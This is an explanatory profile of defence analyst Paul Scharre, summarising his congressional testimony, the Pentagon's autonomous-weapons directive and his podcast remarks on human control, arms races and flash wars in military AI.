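# Paul Scharre on AI: Congressional Testimony, Interviews and Podcasts

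## Who is Paul Scharre, and why is he asked about AI?

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and military competition between the United States and China. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Earlier he served in the US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. He has testified before the House and Senate armed services committees and given long podcast interviews on AI and war.

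### Career

Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and completed multiple tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*. He traces his interest in robots to a day in Iraq in 2007 when his unit came across a roadside bomb. He told TIME that he expected a technician in a heavy protective suit, but the bomb disposal team sent a small robot.

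Scharre moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that makes policy for the US military. One of the first things he studied there was how robots could keep soldiers farther from threats. He also led work on policy for surveillance programmes and for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. He helped draft two department-wide strategy documents, the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review and the 2012 Defense Strategic Guidance. He studied physics and political economy, and has a doctorate in war studies from King's College London.

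Scharre left the Pentagon in 2013 and has since made his career at CNAS. He began as a fellow, took over its technology programme in 2017, and then became vice president and director of studies, in charge of its research agenda and staff (CNAS, 2021). By September 2023 he was executive vice president. Podcast hosts still sometimes introduce him by the older title, as happened in December 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. CNAS listed him as executive vice president in May 2026, and in December 2026 he was still among the resident experts listed beside its report on loss of control over AI, *Sovereign Agents*.

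His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about autonomous weapons and won the 2019 Colby Award. His second, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about the wider contest over AI and how the United States can prevail over China.

Committees and podcast hosts probably call him because he has fought in two wars and has written the rules that a weapons programme must follow. Few people who comment on AI have done either. He speaks for himself rather than for CNAS, which takes no institutional positions. His Senate testimony, *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* (Scharre, 2024), includes a notice that the views are his alone.

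### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2012, the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from a person, according to a report that year by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Engaging a target means attacking it. Other governments have not adopted this wording, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

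Scharre usually explains the idea through cars. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), a podcast from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, he asked listeners to set aside the image of the robot from the *Terminator* films. Carmakers, he said, add a little autonomy with every model, such as automatic braking or self-parking, and this eventually leads to a car with no steering wheel. Armed forces are automating the work of finding and striking a target in the same way, one task at a time. People remain involved, because a commander still chooses where and when to send a weapon, just as a passenger in a fully self-driving car still chooses the destination.

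Scharre describes autonomy as the freedom of a machine or person to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time. It is a matter of degree and has nothing to do with free will or consciousness. Parents give a child more autonomy as the child grows. A thermostat has very little, since it can only turn the heating on and off around a temperature that somebody has set. On this view, anyone assessing a weapon has to ask how much freedom its users have given it, and within what limits.

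People in the field describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses something and acts on it.

With a human **in the loop**, the machine waits for approval before it goes on. Scharre's everyday example is a computer that prompts its user to click before it runs a backup. Many weapons today have a human in the loop because a person picks the target. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces have used since the Second World War, even though nobody can call these missiles back after launch.

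With a human **on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A thermostat works this way when its owner is at home. The air and missile defences that guard ships and bases also work this way. They have an automatic mode for attacks in which missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre said in 2020 that at least 30 countries had such systems, some dating from the 1980s.

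When a human is **out of the loop**, nobody can intervene for some period. The thermostat works this way once its owner leaves the house. The military equivalent is a weapon sent to search an area of sea for a certain type of ship and attack any it finds.

When a thermostat's owner leaves the house, the human goes from on the loop to out of it, although the device hasn't changed. The labels therefore describe an arrangement between people and a machine, which depends largely on how much time the person has to react. Scharre makes the point with Tesla's Autopilot. The driver is supposed to supervise it, and so is officially on the loop. But several fatal crashes have shown that a driver whose attention has drifted can be out of the loop in practice, unable to notice a problem, understand it and react in time at 70 miles an hour.

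Specialists still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, take a position close to Scharre's in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They treat autonomy as a spectrum and think it more useful to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. They exclude software that recommends targets to commanders, because people decide whether to act on the recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues the opposite, that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A narrow definition leaves this software outside the rules for autonomous weapons.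 Horowitz and Kahn think mismatched definitions also contributed to the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

### Directive 3000.09

Scharre led the working group that drafted DoD Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it on 21 November 2012. The directive sets conditions for building and using weapons with autonomous functions but does not ban any.

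The central condition is that developers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other provisions are meant to make failures rarer and less harmful, whether from coding errors, enemy hacking or confusion between operator and machine. A weapon must work as its users expect, stay within a defined area, let them end an attack, and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials oversee development, purchase, testing and fielding, with some exceptions. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, written for the department's news service, that the people who use the weapons remain bound by treaties, rules of engagement and the laws of war, the international rules that protect civilians and limit harm in combat.

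Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. CNAS introduced Scharre's commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by calling the new text the first major policy update since 2012. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled policy on emerging capabilities at the time, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The contents support Horowitz's description. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found that the additions were ethical principles, a flowchart for officials deciding whether a weapon needs review, and a new working group to coordinate the process, with no major new limits on what the military may develop.

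Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, thought the department had wasted an opportunity. It objected that neither version explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides, and that the new one replaces "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". The word "appropriate" lets one document cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts for tanks, which need quite different kinds of supervision, but it also leaves outsiders with no fixed standard to hold the Pentagon to.

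That wording explains a remark of Scharre's that surprises many people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that US officers believe strongly in keeping humans in the loop, but added, "That's not actually official US policy". Under the directive, a commander who knows what a weapon will attack, and where, can exercise judgment by launching it, without approving each strike that follows. When generals promise a human in the loop, they are describing what they prefer and what the military mostly does now, a practice they could drop without violating the directive.

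The policy is now due to change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each attack. Its standard for AI systems includes "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop.

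Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace within a week. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians so that host countries would close their bases to US forces, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Just Security, a website on national security law, described the update as still pending in late July, and no announcement of a new text had been found by early December. The 2023 version therefore seems to be the latest one in public. Congress may also act. Horowitz and Kahn report that the Senate's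 draft of the annual defense bill has dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

### The TIME100 AI list

On 7 September 2023 TIME magazine put Scharre on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI. His employer, CNAS, announced it the same day in *Paul Scharre Named to TIME's Inaugural List of the TIME100/AI* (2023). TIME's short profile covers the robot in Iraq, the directive, the two books and his fears about AI. Asked how rapid progress in AI made him feel, he replied, "I don't know why more people aren't worried." He expected accidents with weaponised AI, and acknowledged that this concern put him in a minority among national security specialists, who tend to care most about staying ahead of competitors.

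TIME's editor-in-chief described the selection the same day in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023). Editors and reporters spent months gathering recommendations from dozens of sources, then cut hundreds of nominations to a hundred and interviewed nearly everyone who remained. They wanted a mix of industry leaders, outsiders working on the ethics of AI, and people applying it to social problems. Jacobs also disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI startups.

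He gave no scoring method and did not name the sources, so a reader cannot tell why Scharre made the list and some other defence analyst did not. The listing shows that journalists who had spent months asking around considered Scharre a leading voice on military AI in 2023, but not that he changed any official's decisions. The directive is much stronger evidence of influence, since Scharre led the drafting and its central phrase was still in the policy after the 2023 revision, although a working group wrote it and Carter had to sign it. Lists like this one also make the people on them more prominent, and by March 2024 Scharre had included the TIME listing in the curriculum vitae he submitted to the Senate.

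### Main appearances

Scharre has spoken to several kinds of audience since *Army of None* came out. Carnegie Council's *Paul Scharre* lists two appearances on the podcasts of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, first heard him in 2023 and published a witness biography, USCC's *Paul Scharre*. Two long interviews, CNAS's *Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race* (2025) and CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), are dated within a week of each other in December 2025.

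| Date | Host or committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | Carnegie Council podcast | *Army of None* and autonomous weapons |
| 16 March 2020 | Future of Life Institute, AI Alignment Podcast | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2023 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Testimony to the commission |
| 19 October 2023 | House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Obstacles to change in the Defense Department |
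| 12 March 2024 | Senate Armed Services Committee | US military advantage and technological change |
| 24 July 2024 | Carnegie Council, Artificial Intelligence & Equality podcast | AI, arms control and deterrence |
| 12 December 2025 | Defense One Radio | The global AI arms race |
| 17 December 2025 | 80,000 Hours podcast | How AI could change the nature of war |

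## What has he told Congress?

Since 2017, Scharre has testified to Congress mostly that private companies now make much of the technology armed forces need, and that the Pentagon is slow to buy it. Two of his appearances had less to do with AI. On 15 March 2017 he spoke to the Senate's Airland subcommittee, which oversees Army and Air Force programmes. On 30 January 2018 he testified to the full House Armed Services Committee, at a hearing that covered a simulated war in which the United States lost more than 200 aircraft. Losses on that scale help explain why he later argued for weapons cheap enough to lose.

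### China's technology, January 2018

Scharre testified on 9 January 2018 at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on China's progress in new technologies. The other witnesses were Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and William Carter of CSIS. The House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019) contains the transcript and the witnesses' written statements.

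Scharre ranked China second to the United States in AI and urged members to take its plans seriously. In July 2017 Beijing had published a national strategy to make China the "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030. He cited evidence that the goal was realistic. Since 2014 Chinese researchers had published more papers than American researchers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The organisers of a leading AI conference in 2017 accepted about as many papers from China as from the United States. Chinese teams had dominated an image-recognition contest for two years, and a Chinese start-up had won a face-recognition prize from a US intelligence research agency. He conceded that the number of papers does not prove their quality, that Chinese researchers had less experience overall, and that the United States still led in AI patents.

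He was more worried about how quickly China could put commercial AI to military use. Under military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology between private companies and the armed forces, an advance at a company such as Baidu could reach the military with little delay. The Pentagon, meanwhile, had shut itself off from Silicon Valley with rules it had largely made itself. China was also recruiting people such as Qi Lu, a Chinese-born, American-educated researcher who had recently left a senior post at Microsoft to become Baidu's chief operating officer. Scharre thought the Trump administration's immigration policies might drive more people to make similar moves, and he told members that talent mattered more than money.

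Some of this evidence was weaker than the rest. He gave no example of a Chinese company's AI that the military had adopted, and he relied for much of the argument on a 2017 report by Elsa Kania for his own think tank. He also counted China's 730 million internet users as a major advantage, because AI systems learn from data. Carter answered that American companies collect data all over the world. Facebook alone had more than two billion users, more than China's population.

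The sharpest disagreement concerned CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. Scharre wanted it to review smaller stakes, joint ventures and more kinds of technology. Representative Rick Larsen asked how Congress could write such a law without trying to keep up with each new invention. Scharre suggested requiring the executive branch to keep a regularly updated list of critical technologies. He later added that officials should report to Congress on it.

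Cheng thought the list would only grow. The government already kept one for export controls, and officials there had "every disincentive to ever remove any technology from the list". They look careful when they add a technology and take the blame if something goes wrong after they remove one. Cheng feared that a longer list would drive away the foreign investment that American start-ups depend on.

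Carter had agreed that CFIUS needed a wider scope, but he doubted that anyone could write a workable list. He said AI and quantum computing were more like computers than stealth technology because their civilian uses were so large. A list broad enough to catch everything that mattered for security could cripple the economy. He also said that AI often becomes dangerous only when someone combines several technologies that look harmless on their own, so reviewing deals one at a time could miss the risk.

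Congress adopted something close to Scharre's proposal that August. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act allowed CFIUS to review some investments that don't give the investor control, if the American company deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Carter had asked for attention to both non-controlling stakes and data. A companion law required the executive branch to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" for export control, and any technology it adds also counts as critical for CFIUS.

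The list hardly grew in the first years, contrary to Cheng's prediction. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI. Its first control on AI software, in January 2020, covered only a narrow type used to analyse geographic imagery. This fits Carter's objection better, since officials evidently struggled to say which AI they meant. When Washington took stronger action against Chinese AI in October 2022, it restricted advanced chips, which officials can define by their performance.

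Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, asked what the government should do to stay competitive in AI. Scharre said it would never match Google and Facebook's spending, so it should concentrate on getting their technology into use. He also warned of "safety and control and vulnerability problems" in the most advanced systems. If airports used AI to scan luggage, for example, someone might trick the software and smuggle a bomb through. He supported Khanna's idea of an AI centre inside the Defense Department, but Cheng thought it would be one more bureaucracy working under the same bad purchasing rules. The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that June.

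### AI and human rights, May 2018

In May 2018, Scharre testified to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House. His statement, the Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes how the same tools could serve both a police state and the people resisting it.

Phones, purchases, web searches and messages already record most of what people in a modern city do. The labour needed to go through all these records has protected people. AI removes much of that protection, because software can recognise faces and transcribe and translate speech for a whole population at once. A government could also find patterns in everyone's data, apply them to what it knows about one person to predict dissent, and act before that person has done anything.

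Dissidents gain because software lets people use expertise they haven't learned themselves. Anyone can download a chess program that plays like a grandmaster, and a citizen with face-recognition software could identify an abusive officer from a phone video. Governments also find secrets harder to keep when information is so easy to copy. Scharre gave the example of an Australian student who noticed in January 2018 that online maps of joggers' routes, recorded by their fitness trackers, showed the location of secret military bases. Journalists then identified some of the joggers by hand. AI could do this on a much larger scale.

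Scharre told the commission that he did not intend to estimate the net effect. He compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that people with opposing aims would all use. He thought the important question was whether AI would concentrate power or spread it, and he saw features that could do either. The most advanced systems needed large datasets and a lot of computing power, but many AI tools were free to download.

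That was a reasonable conclusion in 2018, although his own examples tend to favour the state. A government can compel companies to hand over data and run surveillance every day, while the dissidents in his account depend on a leak, a lucky video or somebody else's carelessness.

### Replicator, October 2023

Scharre returned to the House Armed Services Committee on 19 October 2023, when Russia and Ukraine had been fighting with cheap drones for more than a year. The hearing was about Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced that August. The programme was meant to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, within 18 to 24 months.

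Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, called the effort necessary. For decades the price of each American ship and aircraft had risen, so the military had bought fewer of them. Each was excellent, but there were too few for a war with China. He wanted to keep aircraft carriers and stealth bombers and add large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems that factories could replace as fast as the enemy destroyed them.

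Scharre's main evidence was the war in Ukraine. He cited an estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine could keep fighting despite these losses because it bought cheap commercial models. Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone cost around $100,000, cheap enough that Ukrainian troops often let it pass rather than use a scarce missile on it. He said drones had not replaced infantry and artillery, but constant surveillance from the air made it hard for either side to gather troops for a surprise attack.

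He then turned to how long the Pentagon takes to develop weapons. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, a major weapons programme took an average of 11 years from its start until the first units were ready for use. The United States had mobilised for and fought the Second World War in six years. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, another witness, added almost eight years for the decisions and budgeting that come before a programme starts, for a total of nearly 20.

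The 11-year average is a poor guide to how long a small drone should take, because it covers the largest and most complicated systems. Scharre had told the same committee in 2018 that a slow, deliberate process was about right for an aircraft carrier the Navy would keep for 50 years, but that the Pentagon tended to handle everything this way. It had moved faster in Iraq and Afghanistan, for instance with armoured vehicles built to survive roadside bombs, but only after the defense secretary stepped in personally.

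The House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024) records the questions that followed. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, feared that the Pentagon would pay for Replicator by cutting long-range missiles, which he thought more urgent. Scharre agreed that missiles should not be cut to fund it and suggested cutting ground forces and older short-range aircraft instead. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute would have given up a few missiles to get the drones started.

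Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and former Marine officer, asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine already had. "Certainly not on any timeline that we're currently on," Scharre replied. Ukraine was fielding tens of thousands of drones, more than Replicator's target. At the loss rate he had quoted, 5,000 drones would last Ukraine about two weeks.

Representative Chris Deluzio asked about technology companies that refused military work on ethical grounds. Scharre thought the refusals had been "more noise than substance", since Google was working with the Pentagon again and many start-ups were eager to do the same. The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 makes that judgement seem less reliable.

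Clark disputed the central idea, arguing that a contest of numbers favours China. Taiwan is close to China and far from the United States, so China can put targets in the field more cheaply than American forces can hit them. He also read the war in Ukraine differently, believing that the Ukrainians did well because they combined drones cleverly with other forces and kept changing their tactics. Scharre partly agreed. He told members that learning how to use a new technology was among the hardest parts, and he wanted troops and developers to work closely together. But he still considered numbers essential for the United States.

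Clark also brought up human control. He told Deluzio that the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons would require complicated arrangements for commanders to decide when a system could kill. Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original directive, had answered the same question without mentioning human control. Neither his written statement nor the one he gave the Senate five months later discusses human control or accidents. Both hearings were about buying technology and staying ahead of rivals, which may explain the omission. But members were considering thousands of autonomous systems on a two-year schedule, and few witnesses could have told them more than Scharre about what might go wrong.

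Replicator missed its target. Press accounts put deliveries by August 2025, when its 24 months ended, in the hundreds rather than the thousands. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command and started a separate programme, with about $1 billion, to buy small attack drones in far larger numbers by 2027. Scharre had warned that the Pentagon often struggled to turn small successes into large ones, and Greenwalt had said the odds were "pretty much stacked against success". The Pentagon is still pursuing the idea of cheap mass, which Replicator was supposed to prove. Clark's doubt about whether it would work against China remains unresolved because nobody has tried it there.

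### The Pentagon and world research, March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Scharre gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a broader explanation of why the Pentagon was falling behind. The Defense Department, he wrote, had controlled 36 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and now controlled 3 percent. Weapons designers, who had once set the direction of technology, now had to react to what companies were doing.

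The drop has two causes. The American share of world research spending fell from nearly 70 percent to 30 percent, and within the United States, private companies took over most of the spending from the federal government. Scharre's percentages imply that the Pentagon went from about half of American research spending to about a tenth, so the change at home did more than the rise of other countries. The Pentagon's research budget did not necessarily shrink, since research spending grew enormously everywhere. But its smaller share supports his conclusion that more money alone would not restore its old position. If the Pentagon tripled its research budget, roughly 90 percent of the world's spending would still be outside its control.

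His figures on computing are less reliable. He told senators that the computing used to train the most advanced AI systems had grown ten billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. These two numbers do not agree. Doubling every six months for 14 years multiplies the starting amount by about 270 million. To grow ten billionfold in that time, computing would have to double about every five months. He cited a paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues from March 2022, only 12 years after 2010, and doubling every six months for 12 years multiplies the starting amount by about 17 million.

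Small differences in a doubling time produce huge differences in the total, so one of his numbers may be rounded from a more accurate one. His general point still holds, because growth of 270 million times is extraordinary. His comparisons are a bigger problem. He compared the six-month doubling with Moore's Law, the old pattern in which chip performance doubled about every 24 months. Over 14 years, Moore's Law gives a 128-fold improvement. Most of the remaining growth in training compute came from companies buying more chips, designing them specially for AI and running them for longer. He also remarked that missiles were not ten billion times faster than in 2010. But that compares a weapon's performance with an input to building AI systems, and nobody would claim that AI had become ten billion times more capable.

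At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Global Security Challenges and U.S. Strategy* (2024), the chairman, Jack Reed, asked Scharre to assess the Pentagon's technology strategy. Scharre complained that the Pentagon's list of 14 critical technologies set no priorities, and called it "a shopping list." One senior official had put robotics and AI first, and a later one had chosen hypersonic missiles and directed energy. Scharre wanted a fixed method for ranking technologies that accounted for how fast each was improving. Cheng had warned him six years earlier that officials find it easy to add items to such lists but hard to remove them.

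Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about cyberattacks on the United States and AI-generated lies about candidates during an election. Scharre called the incidents so far "warning shots". He recommended government cybersecurity standards for industry, labels on AI-generated content, and laws like California's that require people to disclose when they are using a bot.

When Senator Mark Kelly asked whether Replicator could change how the Pentagon buys weapons, Scharre said it was too early to tell. Kelly then asked about AI in national strategy. Scharre replied that the United States was giving away its lead, because its best models became freely available and reached China within 18 to 24 months. He wanted the country to protect the "crown jewels" of its AI. This fits awkwardly with his opening statement, which described the race to adopt commercial technology as an "all-too-level playing field".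 If rivals can get the same technology anyway, speed of adoption matters most, as he had argued all morning. Protecting the best models makes sense only if some of the technology is still scarce. The enormous growth in computing he had described suggests that it is, since few companies can afford to train the largest systems.

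## What does he say in interviews about weapons that choose their own targets?

In interviews, Scharre spends much of his time on what could go wrong when weapons pick their own targets and how much of the choosing people should keep, a subject he left out of his Replicator testimony. He gave one of his longest answers on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* on 16 March 2020, when the host, Lucas Perry, asked him where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

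### Whether the laws of war are enough

Scharre began by noting that governments have already accepted, in United Nations talks, that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Under those laws, armies may not aim at civilians, cause civilian harm out of proportion to a target's military value, or attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. A weapon that nobody could use within these rules is already illegal.

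Some people think these rules are enough. They say a new treaty would add nothing, because massacring civilians is already a crime whatever the weapon. They also point out that the law judges results and doesn't require a person to pick each target. In their view, if machines someday make fewer mistakes than soldiers, armies should use them, just as people should use self-driving cars if they prevent crashes.

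Others expect armies to ignore any rule that takes effort, as they did with landmines. Countries that have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines may lay them if they mark and record the minefields so that someone can clear them later. But many countries scattered mines from the air, and millions stayed in the ground after the wars ended. Campaigners responded by demanding a complete ban. On this view, it doesn't matter that someone can imagine a careful use of an autonomous weapon, because armies won't stick to careful uses.

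Some people would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because they want a person to weigh the value of an enemy soldier's life before ending it. The law may have no rule on this only because its drafters assumed that people would always make the choice.

Scharre called the landmine argument "pretty reasonable and defensible" but did not adopt it, and he told Perry that he wasn't claiming the laws of war were insufficient. He argued that only people can be legally responsible, since nobody can put a machine on trial for a war crime. He also thought negotiators should avoid rules tied to a particular technology. Early bans on poison gas covered gas fired in artillery shells, he said, so Germany's first gas attacks in the First World War used canisters that soldiers opened by hand. He preferred to ask which decisions people should make even "if we had all the technology in the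 world".

He left that question open in 2020. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, he said it was "important for humans to bear some moral responsibility for killing". The laws of war do not require this, so he had moved somewhat closer to the people who want a human to weigh an enemy's life.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) gives a reason to go further still. She argues that work on "responsible" military AI mostly concerns legal compliance, and that lawful acts are not always ethical. She describes responsibility as a relation between people in which those who suffer an attack count as human beings, not data points. She would ask whether today's choices are leading to a more violent future, which lawyers who review one weapon at a time are unlikely to answer.

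### Refusing to fire, and living with having fired

Soldiers can refuse a dictator's orders, but a dictator with autonomous weapons would need fewer people to agree. Scharre told Perry that when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, some security forces would not shoot at crowds that included their friends and families. He acknowledged that soldiers often do obey such orders, as they did at Tiananmen Square. In 2025 he added that some of the governments that fell in 1989 might have lasted longer with autonomous weapons. But he doubted that a small group could use them to seize a country unless the country's armed forces were much more automated than any are today.

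He was less sure what to think about the soldiers who do fire. Many live afterwards with post-traumatic stress or with moral injury, the lasting distress of having acted against one's conscience. Some kill themselves. He said that anyone who insists that people must make the decision to kill is choosing to put soldiers through this, and that in the United States a very small part of the population bears it for everybody else. Yet he also asked what kind of society would fight a war and have nobody lose sleep over the killing.

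Scharre dismisses the idea that killing should be personal, or that soldiers should have "skin in the game", which he says he rarely hears from anyone who has fought. He argues that no army wants a fair fight, and that killing at close range with machetes didn't make the killers in Rwanda humane. "Many of the objections to autonomous weapons are objections to war," he said. That is a fair reply to complaints about distance, since artillery and bombers also kill from far away. But it doesn't answer his own point about dictators, because artillery needs a crew that can refuse to fire.

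### Accidents and the arms race

Scharre distinguishes the danger that autonomous weapons will fail from the danger that they will work. They might fail because AI systems often perform well in familiar conditions and badly when the conditions change slightly. Carmakers can test on real roads, and he noted that the self-driving car company Waymo also simulated 10 million miles a day. An army can't test a weapon in a war that hasn't happened yet. It also faces an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon, whereas pedestrians generally try to avoid being hit by cars.

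If an autonomous weapon shot down another country's aircraft by mistake during a crisis, the government that owned the weapon would have to persuade an angry rival that nobody had meant to do it. The rival's leaders would meanwhile feel pressure to strike back. Scharre thought this probably wouldn't start a war, but it could make the crisis much harder to calm.

Scharre would not call the situation in 2020 an arms race. Political scientists use the term for military spending above normal levels, and he said this one would be "a very strange one because no one is building the weapons." He knew of no openly declared programme to build a fully autonomous weapon. He also thought armies had reasons to keep people involved, since a weapon is no use if it does the wrong thing or the enemy takes it over. His description was out of date within six years, because jamming in Ukraine had given both armies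 a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

### How speed removes people

When *Army of None* came out in 2018, Scharre discussed what drives autonomous weapons, and what limits them, in a podcast for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. In 2024 he went on *Your Undivided Attention*, the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, where the hosts asked whether the trend towards autonomous warfare was inevitable. The show notes link to a simulated dogfight in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0.

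He explained the process most fully to 80,000 Hours. It starts with the automatic mode of ships' air defences, where engagements already happen too fast for a person to approve each shot. Armies have little experience using that mode in combat, and Patriot missile batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

The number of trained pilots limits how many remotely controlled drones an army can use. Ten thousand drones need about 10,000 pilots, and pilots take time to train. That limit disappears if one person can launch a hundred drones that fly themselves. Software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, so an army with software that can replace pilots has a reason to build as many drones as its factories can make.

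The next step is the swarm, in which drones work together. They could attack from several directions at once and reorganise their communications when some drones are lost. Scharre compares today's armies to sports teams, which rarely put more than about a dozen players on the field. Football with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different organisation. Armies divide into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, but software might be able to direct 10,000 drones that way.

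A side that waits for human approval would then react more slowly than one that doesn't. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Both sides might prefer to keep people in the loop but remove them anyway, because each fears being slower. In what Chinese scholars call the battlefield singularity, commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to step into the fighting.

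Scharre calls what could go wrong at that point a flash war. He compares it to stock markets, where trading programs respond to one another within milliseconds and have sometimes driven prices down before anyone understood why. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. These work because everyone trading on the exchange has to stop when it does. Countries at war have no authority above them that can impose a halt, or as he put it on the Odd Lots podcast episode *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), war has no referee. Missile strikes also can't be undone, whereas exchanges can cancel some of the trades made during a crash.

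Scharre would like each military to build circuit breakers into its weapons, so that after a certain point a weapon stops until a person tells it to continue. This would limit the damage from a malfunction. Militaries would still be under pressure to act fast, since a force that pauses while its enemy keeps going may lose, and he admits he doesn't know how anyone would enforce a speed limit on war. He also suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Cold War deal that kept American and Soviet ships from provoking each other by accident. Countries would tell one another how their drones will behave at close quarters. He means it for tense periods of peace and doesn't expect it to hold in a war.

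A flash war fought with missiles or ground troops would be very fast for a war but slow compared with a market crash. Missiles still take perhaps 20 minutes to reach their targets, and Scharre thinks a large exchange might last about ten hours. A ground invasion would take days at least. Leaders might therefore have time to call each other. The comparison with a market crash fits cyberattacks better, since they can take down a country's digital systems in seconds. Scharre also concedes that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars, so the case for a flash war depends on the comparison with markets and on reasoning about incentives.

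### The man in the alley

Scharre's argument for keeping people involved rests on what machines can learn from data. He asks listeners to imagine that a drone's camera shows a man in a dark alley holding either a rifle or a rake. Engineers could collect thousands of pictures of both, in different light and from different angles, and train software that would probably tell them apart better than a person. Each picture has a correct answer, so the engineers can measure how often the software is right.

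If the man is holding a rifle, he may still be a civilian, since people in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves. And a man holding a shovel may be an enemy fighter who has just buried a bomb. Telling them apart depends on local habits and earlier events that the picture doesn't show, and engineers have no large collection of such cases with reliable answers. Scharre allows that newer AI systems, which can combine many kinds of information, might come to a judgement, but he would be very cautious about relying on it.

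Scharre has made this kind of targeting decision himself. On patrol in the mountains of Afghanistan, he watched a man below him through a gap in the rocks. The man was talking, but Scharre couldn't tell whether anyone was listening. He might have been reporting the patrol's position by radio, and Scharre's team had already met someone who did that using goats as cover. Scharre settled in with his sniper rifle. Then the man started to sing, which Scharre thought would be a strange way to pass on military information. He relaxed, decided the man was a goat herder enjoying the view, and left.

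The story gives an example of a clue that can matter but that nobody would have thought to program in beforehand. It isn't evidence that people judge such cases better than machines on average, because soldiers who guessed wrong seldom tell their stories on podcasts.

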